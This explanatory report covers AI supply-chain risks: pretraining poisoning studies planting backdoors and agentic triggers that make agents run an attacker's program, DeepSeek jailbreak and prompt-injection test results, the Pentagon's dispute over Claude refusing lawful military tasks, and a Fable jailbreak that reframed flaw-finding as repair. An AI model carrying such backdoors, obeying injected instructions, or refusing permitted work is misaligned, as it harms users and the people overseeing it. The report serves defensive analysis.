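The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest published test of how much bad data it takes to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each with a trigger phrase just before random text. They wanted the models to write normally until the phrase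 appeared and then produce gibberish.

A hundred documents were too few. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-weight models trained on 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that share would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as 250 documents contain. Almost anyone can put 250 documents on the web, though the attacker still has to get them past the developer's filters.

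In later training, too, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Mercor is one such contractor, although nobody has reported that the March attackers altered its data.

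The behaviour in the main experiment was simple and harmless. Anthropic limits the finding to backdoors of this kind, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the finding does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it gradually did in a separate test where the researchers had taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger.

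A follow-up in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al.), tested a much more dangerous attack. It trained models of up to 4 billion weights, poisoning only the first stage of training, and turned them into agents that operate a computer. The goal was an agent that would download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. That measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because if every prompt were equally vulnerable, an agent that ran the command in 8% of attempts would get the same score. But an attacker may need only one success, and an agent in daily use has many opportunities to run the command.

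Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, with figures that imply about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% level, or 2,000 times the number in the gibberish experiment. When they cut this to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. A harmful action is evidently much harder to plant than gibberish. Larger models were more vulnerable, however. The file-path trigger scored 13% in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 52% in one with 1.7 billion. The researchers expect the danger to grow with size but lacked the resources to test that. Two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 2025 experiment, so this study extends that work and is not an independent replication.

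Ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general ability and never ran the attacker's program on a standard set of harmless commands. Searching for the trigger is impractical if it is a random string. A string of ten characters, each chosen from 100 possibilities, has 10²⁰ combinations, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

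Testers are more likely to find triggers like the file path, because they can guess whom an attacker would target. A defence ministry could test a model with the names of its own departments, systems and suppliers. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for signs of a trigger inside a model. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights, and it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response.

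### What governments know about DeepSeek

Officials have scrutinized DeepSeek's models more than those of any other Chinese developer, but three accusations often get mixed together in public debate: that DeepSeek sends users' data to China, that its safeguards are weak, and that it has planted a backdoor.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's app and online service send user data to China. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores personal data there. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the company had also sent users' prompts to a Beijing affiliate of ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers that month. Running a copy of the model's weights on an agency's own servers sends no data to China unless the surrounding software does.

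The main evidence on safeguards comes from tests published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. In simulations, such agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

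Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware and treated ordinary weaknesses as a foreign threat. His objection is partly fair, because a model that is easy to trick can endanger its users without anyone intending it. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI, which is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figures are out of date as a guide to its current ones. Weak safeguards remain a problem among Chinese developers, as British and American testers found with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

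The closest thing to evidence of a backdoor comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which published a test of DeepSeek's R1 model in November 2025. CrowdStrike wrote 121 versions of each of 50 programming tasks, some mentioning subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and gave R1 each version five times. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no such subject, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system in Tibet.

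If the Tibet prompt was one of the 121 versions, it produced 250 answers, 68 of them flawed, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With so many versions, some would do badly by chance. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had taught it to associate certain subjects with bad behaviour in general, and did not accuse DeepSeek of planting the effect. A saboteur would also want something more dependable than 20 extra flawed answers in 250. The finding is poor evidence that DeepSeek intended the effect, but it is a good reason not to use R1 for sensitive code without review.

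Most government bans rest on the first concern. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app in January 2025. Within days, Taiwan, Australia and Texas barred DeepSeek from government systems, and the Czech Republic later did the same. These bans are easy to justify, because officials lose little by using another chatbot and might otherwise type confidential material into a service in China. But the bans target a brand, so an agency can comply and still buy an American company's product that contains a Chinese model. In March 2026, for example, the American software company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a fact it had not mentioned at the launch.

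### Component lists, signatures and tests

A software bill of materials lists the name and version of every component in a product. Standards bodies have extended the two main formats to AI, so a list can also name the base model and the training data. An agency that required such a list would learn if a product contained Kimi or DeepSeek, provided the seller told the truth. Details of the training data are harder to get because few developers publish them.

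A digital signature is a code that the publisher computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone can check it, and the check fails if even one number in the file has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation released a standard tool for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia signs models that it publishes. Checking a signature would reveal that an intruder had replaced a model on Hugging Face, but not that the training data was poisoned, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

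| Check | Altered LiteLLM versions | Model with a trained-in backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Would have let owners find affected systems quickly, but not stopped the theft | Identifies the base model |
| Proof that a release came from the project's build system | Would have exposed both versions, if installers had required it | No help |
| Waiting several days before installing | Would have avoided both versions | Little help, since a backdoor can stay hidden for months |
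| Trial on an isolated computer | Would probably have caught 1.82.8, but could have missed 1.82.7 | Works only if the tester hits the trigger |
| Limits on what a running program may do | Could have blocked the transfer of stolen passwords | Could block the harmful command |

Component lists usually cover what is in the finished product, not the tools used to make it. This gap mattered in March because LiteLLM was built using Trivy, a scanner that had been compromised. A customer could have had a complete component list without knowing that LiteLLM depended on Trivy.

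FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived permission for a particular build process, would have prevented the attack. It would have made the stolen passwords useless. But the attackers' code was running inside LiteLLM's build environment, and if scanning and publishing had still shared that environment, the code might have used the short-lived permission during a real release. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers and moved scanning and publishing into separate environments, which prevents that too.

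The easiest defence is to wait a few days before installing a new release. PyPI gives three days as an example and the FBI seven, and either would have been long enough to avoid the package compromised in March, which was available for less than three hours. But someone still has to find the problem, and in March that was a user who had installed the package immediately. If everyone waits, detection depends on the security companies that scan new releases. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, while AI helps attackers exploit them faster, so PyPI recommends making an exception for security updates.

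For poisoned models, Hu and colleagues have the most confidence in controlling what an agent does. An agent that cannot run an unfamiliar program without a person's approval is much less dangerous, whatever its trigger and whoever planted it. Requiring approval removes some of the convenience that makes agents worth using, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. An agency could require approval only for a few risky actions, such as running downloaded code or sending files outside its network, and let the agent do the rest alone.

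## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026, the US Defense Department used two laws against tampering to exclude Anthropic, an American company, from its systems. The department identified no case of Anthropic sabotaging its models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A court in San Francisco ruled against one exclusion in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

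### What the laws were written for

Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that a global technology industry gave enemies a way into military systems. A 2010 Senate report warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the San Francisco ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

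Under this law, a supply-chain risk exists if an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on or disrupt it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives other agencies similar powers, with a wider definition in section 4713 of Title 41. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that definition covers interference by "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

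Both laws require the agency head to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency can then refuse the supplier's products and stop contractors from using them in certain work for the agency. Section 3252 gives the agency no power over contractors' unrelated business with the supplier.

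| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Defense Department | Any agency head |
| Source of the threat | An adversary | Any person |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

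### How a contract dispute became a designation

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out the two disputed uses throughout this period.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

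On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower and covered only work for the department. Its offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

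In response to the broader announcement, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

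### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

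Hours later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the designation was still "in full force and effect" under the other law (Breaking Defense, 2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in the military's AI supply during a war (MeriTalk).

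In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion 2-1. The dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

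No decision on that request had been reported by the start of December, so the section 4713 exclusion was still in force. Contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts but could use it for other customers. Even so, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic may therefore lose customers who are legally free to use Claude.

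### The department's case

The department's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude in an overseas operation then under way, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

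Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, an executive could have delayed an urgent military decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

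Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a refusal that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered while using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security users. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

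### Anthropic's case

Anthropic and its supporters answer that refusing a contract term openly is not sabotage. Anthropic also gave evidence that it could not interfere during an operation. The copies of Claude on the department's systems do not change after installation, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

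The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company might hide changes in a future version.

Anthropic also has good grounds for saying that the department punished it for its views. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March. Michael's four-page memorandum of that date, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

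The D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Lin found that the government had not shown it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The refusal is a good explanation for ending a contract, but not for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which government lawyers conceded had no basis in the statute.

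### How the designation fits the statutes

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different definitions of supply-chain risk. Section 3252 requires the risk to come from an adversary, and Lin ruled that a supplier does not become one by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. Under Section 4713, the risk can come from any person, so Anthropic's loyalty matters much less.

The harder question is whether Anthropic might commit one of the listed acts. Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden attacks, not open positions in a negotiation. The D.C. Circuit found that the restrictions Anthropic admits building into Claude posed enough risk under section 4713. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

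Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items are sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" also means something hostile or underhand. The government can reply that Congress must have chosen "any person" to reach beyond adversaries. But "any person" would still do that if it covered only criminals and disloyal employees, and not a supplier that states its limits openly.

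Both laws also require the interference to be aimed at spying on a system or at denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing its use. A trained refusal can deny a user a function, but the contract terms alone cannot, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

Lin found only stock phrases about less intrusive measures in the department's files and letters to Congress. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The department later argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That argument has some merit, since the usual ban on subcontracts with excluded companies exempts off-the-shelf products, but Michael's memorandum did not mention the argument.

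The courts also disagreed about notice. The D.C. Circuit did not require advance notice, accepting that the department had informed Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic, and thought the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access. But on 18 August, in a case under a different law, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the department should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company.

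Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the designation "legally dubious" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an article on the separate export order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

### The comparison with Huawei and Kaspersky

Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more typically uses the label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Congress barred federal agencies from using software from Russia's Kaspersky in 2017 and restricted their use of equipment from China's Huawei in 2018. Officials feared that Moscow or Beijing could force the companies to help with espionage, even if their managers objected. Kaspersky's antivirus software could read almost any file on a computer, which made it useful for spying. Both companies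 denied being a threat.

Neither ban required proof of sabotage, which supports the Pentagon's argument that it may act on a risk before any harm occurs. But a foreign government's power over a supplier is dangerous because the customer cannot tell when the government will use it, and no contract can remove it. Anthropic, by contrast, had put its two limits in writing, and the department could have avoided them by buying another model.

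### Whether a safety limit is a supply risk

A developer can limit a model through contract terms, filters that check requests, or training. On the department's systems, the contract terms cannot stop Claude from working, and the monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A mid-task refusal could therefore come only from Claude's training.

The department can look for such refusals before it installs a model, but testing is better at finding common ones than rare ones. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. The chance of seeing no refusals in 500 test prompts is:

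0.999^500 ≈ 61%

With 3,000 prompts it falls to about 5%, if the tests resemble real use. Every supplier's model has this problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Replacing Claude therefore reduces the risk only if the replacement refuses fewer legitimate requests.

A sensible test of whether a developer's limit on its product is a supply-chain risk is whether the customer knows about it. A stated limit may make the product unsuitable for the buyer but doesn't deceive anyone, while a hidden one could cause a failure in combat even if the developer meant well. By this test, Anthropic's two contract limits were not a supply-chain risk, though Claude's broader training could cause refusals that neither side expected. If stated limits can lead to exclusion, developers have a reason to keep quiet about them. The industry group CCIA objects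 that the ruling widens the activities that count as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

The government's arguments are hard to reconcile. It won in Washington because Anthropic had refused a contract term, but in San Francisco its lawyers said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the main danger, signing the contract would not have removed it.

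### Ways to depend less on one supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, yet the order kept Claude in use for up to six months. A customer that needs months to replace a model cannot easily do so during a war. The department could keep a second model connected and tested on the same tasks, but it would have to pay for a system it rarely used and make sure that contractors' products could switch too.

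Contracts could also require a supplier to give long notice before ending service and to disclose the refusals it has trained into a model. The two sides could agree on exceptions before an operation, so nobody would need to call the company during one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and a contract could have made that offer binding.

A supplier cannot switch off models that run on government machines, and the department already had this protection with Claude. The department would still need the supplier for newer versions. It could retrain an open-weight model itself to remove refusals, but Chinese developers lead in such models. Removing refusals also would not make a model reliable enough to choose targets, and Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not reliable enough.

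## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence. The department worried that they might fail to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the Pentagon had objected that Claude might refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. The United States had never used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

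### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic made Fable available to anyone, with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the programme includes roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

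*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the release several times and officials did not object. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

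| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the letter; Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress, from both parties, send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected organisations use Mythos again |
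| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The 26 June letter removed the Mythos licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

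Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these conditions from a letter that Reuters saw. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

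In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard.

### The legal basis

Early reports gave different but compatible accounts of why Lutnick had acted. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the News Times, said he gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models. Lutnick stated a risk of diversion, as the regulation he used requires, but did not give the facts behind it.

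He relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS send an "is-informed" letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

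Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The order's scope is harder to defend because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including a Canadian using Claude to review contracts.

The procedure is also in dispute. The four members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer resolves the question under the regulation but not under the statute.

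### What counts as an export

An order like this could control the model's weights, foreign employees' access to them, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The legal case is strongest for controlling the weights and weakest for controlling ordinary use, the part that affected Anthropic's customers.

Sending a model's weights to a server in Paris sends a complete copy of the technology abroad, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit with export law. But the only specific rule for weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. This gap may not matter much, because an is-informed letter can cover an item that has no rule of its own. Still, a control on weights would not have affected Fable's users, because the weights never leave the servers and users receive only answers.

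The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code to foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that employees who work directly with weights probably receive a release. Employees who only type questions into Claude receive no more than a customer does. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, so an engineer who could open the weight files but never has may not have received an export.

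The company could also argue that weights resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. The government could answer that weights are the main product of an expensive and secret process, and reveal far more than an ordinary program does. Rozenshtein objects on practical grounds that barring foreign researchers could remove some of the people best able to fix the safeguards.

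The government has a plausible argument for controlling some dangerous answers. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Claude wrote instructions for building such a tool and sent them to a user in Shanghai, the answer itself might be an export. The government would avoid the argument about release because the user would clearly have received the answer.

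This theory does not fit Lutnick's order. The order names the two models rather than a type of answer, and it does not say which controlled items the models could help someone build. A control on dangerous answers also would not cover harmless ones, such as a recipe or a translated email. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

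The dispute over ordinary use is about what a customer receives. The BIS advisory opinions that had left rented computing power uncontrolled did the same for remote use of software, as long as the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable's users send text and get text back. Mayer Brown takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

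The government's best reply is that a rival could acquire some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also reverse-engineer object code into something like source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation also requires many answers, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

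Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, has employees in Canada and argues that Lutnick exceeded his authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the company filed the case, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, companies still would not know whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### What the jailbreak revealed

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The day before Sacks's post, Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

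Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers tested Fable on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but helped when the researchers presented the work as repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

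Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and not a real bypass. An attacker could still benefit, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, but attackers already had other models that could do the same. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, all succeeded when the company gave them the same task.

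Anthropic chose both the tests and the reviewer, but there is a little independent evidence from the government's side. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, found both the original and the revised safeguards extremely strong.

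The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was, but it is a weaker guide to what a more determined attacker might have found next. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. The underlying model could be exceptionally dangerous even if Amazon had extracted only something routine from it.

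Concern that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, may also have prompted officials to act. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos, whose partners could use its hacking capabilities without jailbreaking Fable. But the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

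Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made some observers suspect a political motive for the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and no other developer is known to have received a similar letter that June. Neither fact proves that Lutnick acted to punish the company, but he made the suspicion harder to dismiss by keeping his evidence private.

### How a failed safeguard became a leak

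Anthropic protected Mythos by choosing who could use it. It could not do that with Fable, so it relied on safeguards to keep hostile users from accessing the same hacking capabilities. If those safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service could use the capabilities remotely, without stealing the model's weights. Lutnick treated that possibility as a diversion risk, much as BIS would treat a server that might reach the wrong buyer.

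Unlike a smuggled server, which gives its new owner all of its computing power, a jailbreak may unlock only a single task. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block anything that looks dangerous. As a safety margin, it sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. The company says Amazon's method got past the classifiers only within this margin and did not unlock dangerous abilities. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

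After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If the figure were exactly 99% and every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have this chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The real risk is lower than this calculation suggests. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it can ban an account that keeps trying. But the calculation shows why no advanced model could be on the market if any successful jailbreak justified banning it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that safeguards should make misuse harder, since nobody can make it impossible.

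Governments therefore need a threshold, and Hoefer describes two ways to set it. They could ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, a test that would have counted against this order. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if attackers could get that ability elsewhere. The second approach is easier to apply, because officials would not need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover almost every leading model.

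Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that mostly follows the first approach. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria. Applied to Amazon's finding, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, the scale would give roughly these results:

| Criterion | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| How far the user gets beyond existing tools | Hardly at all, since weaker models did the same |
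| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Few |
| How easily someone could turn it into an attack | Not very, because it took several manual steps |
| How easily others could learn the technique | Difficult at first, but easy after the press coverage |

The last row shows a drawback of making such disputes public. Those who wrote the scale also have an interest in mild scores, because they sell AI models or access to them. A government tester could use the same four criteria and reach a different result.

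Anthropic says the improved classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and that Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make Fable worse for defence.

### Why the order sorted users by nationality

A ban on foreigners is a strange response to a faulty safeguard. The order would have barred a security team at a French hospital from using Fable but would have let an American criminal keep using it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that nothing would have stopped an American from forwarding Claude's answers abroad.

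Christakis thinks officials wanted to withdraw the models from everyone and used the only legal tool that worked immediately. They had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, Americans included. American law has no recall power for AI like the one for unsafe medicines. Emergency sanctions powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop. Export law could be applied quickly, but it could restrict only foreigners.

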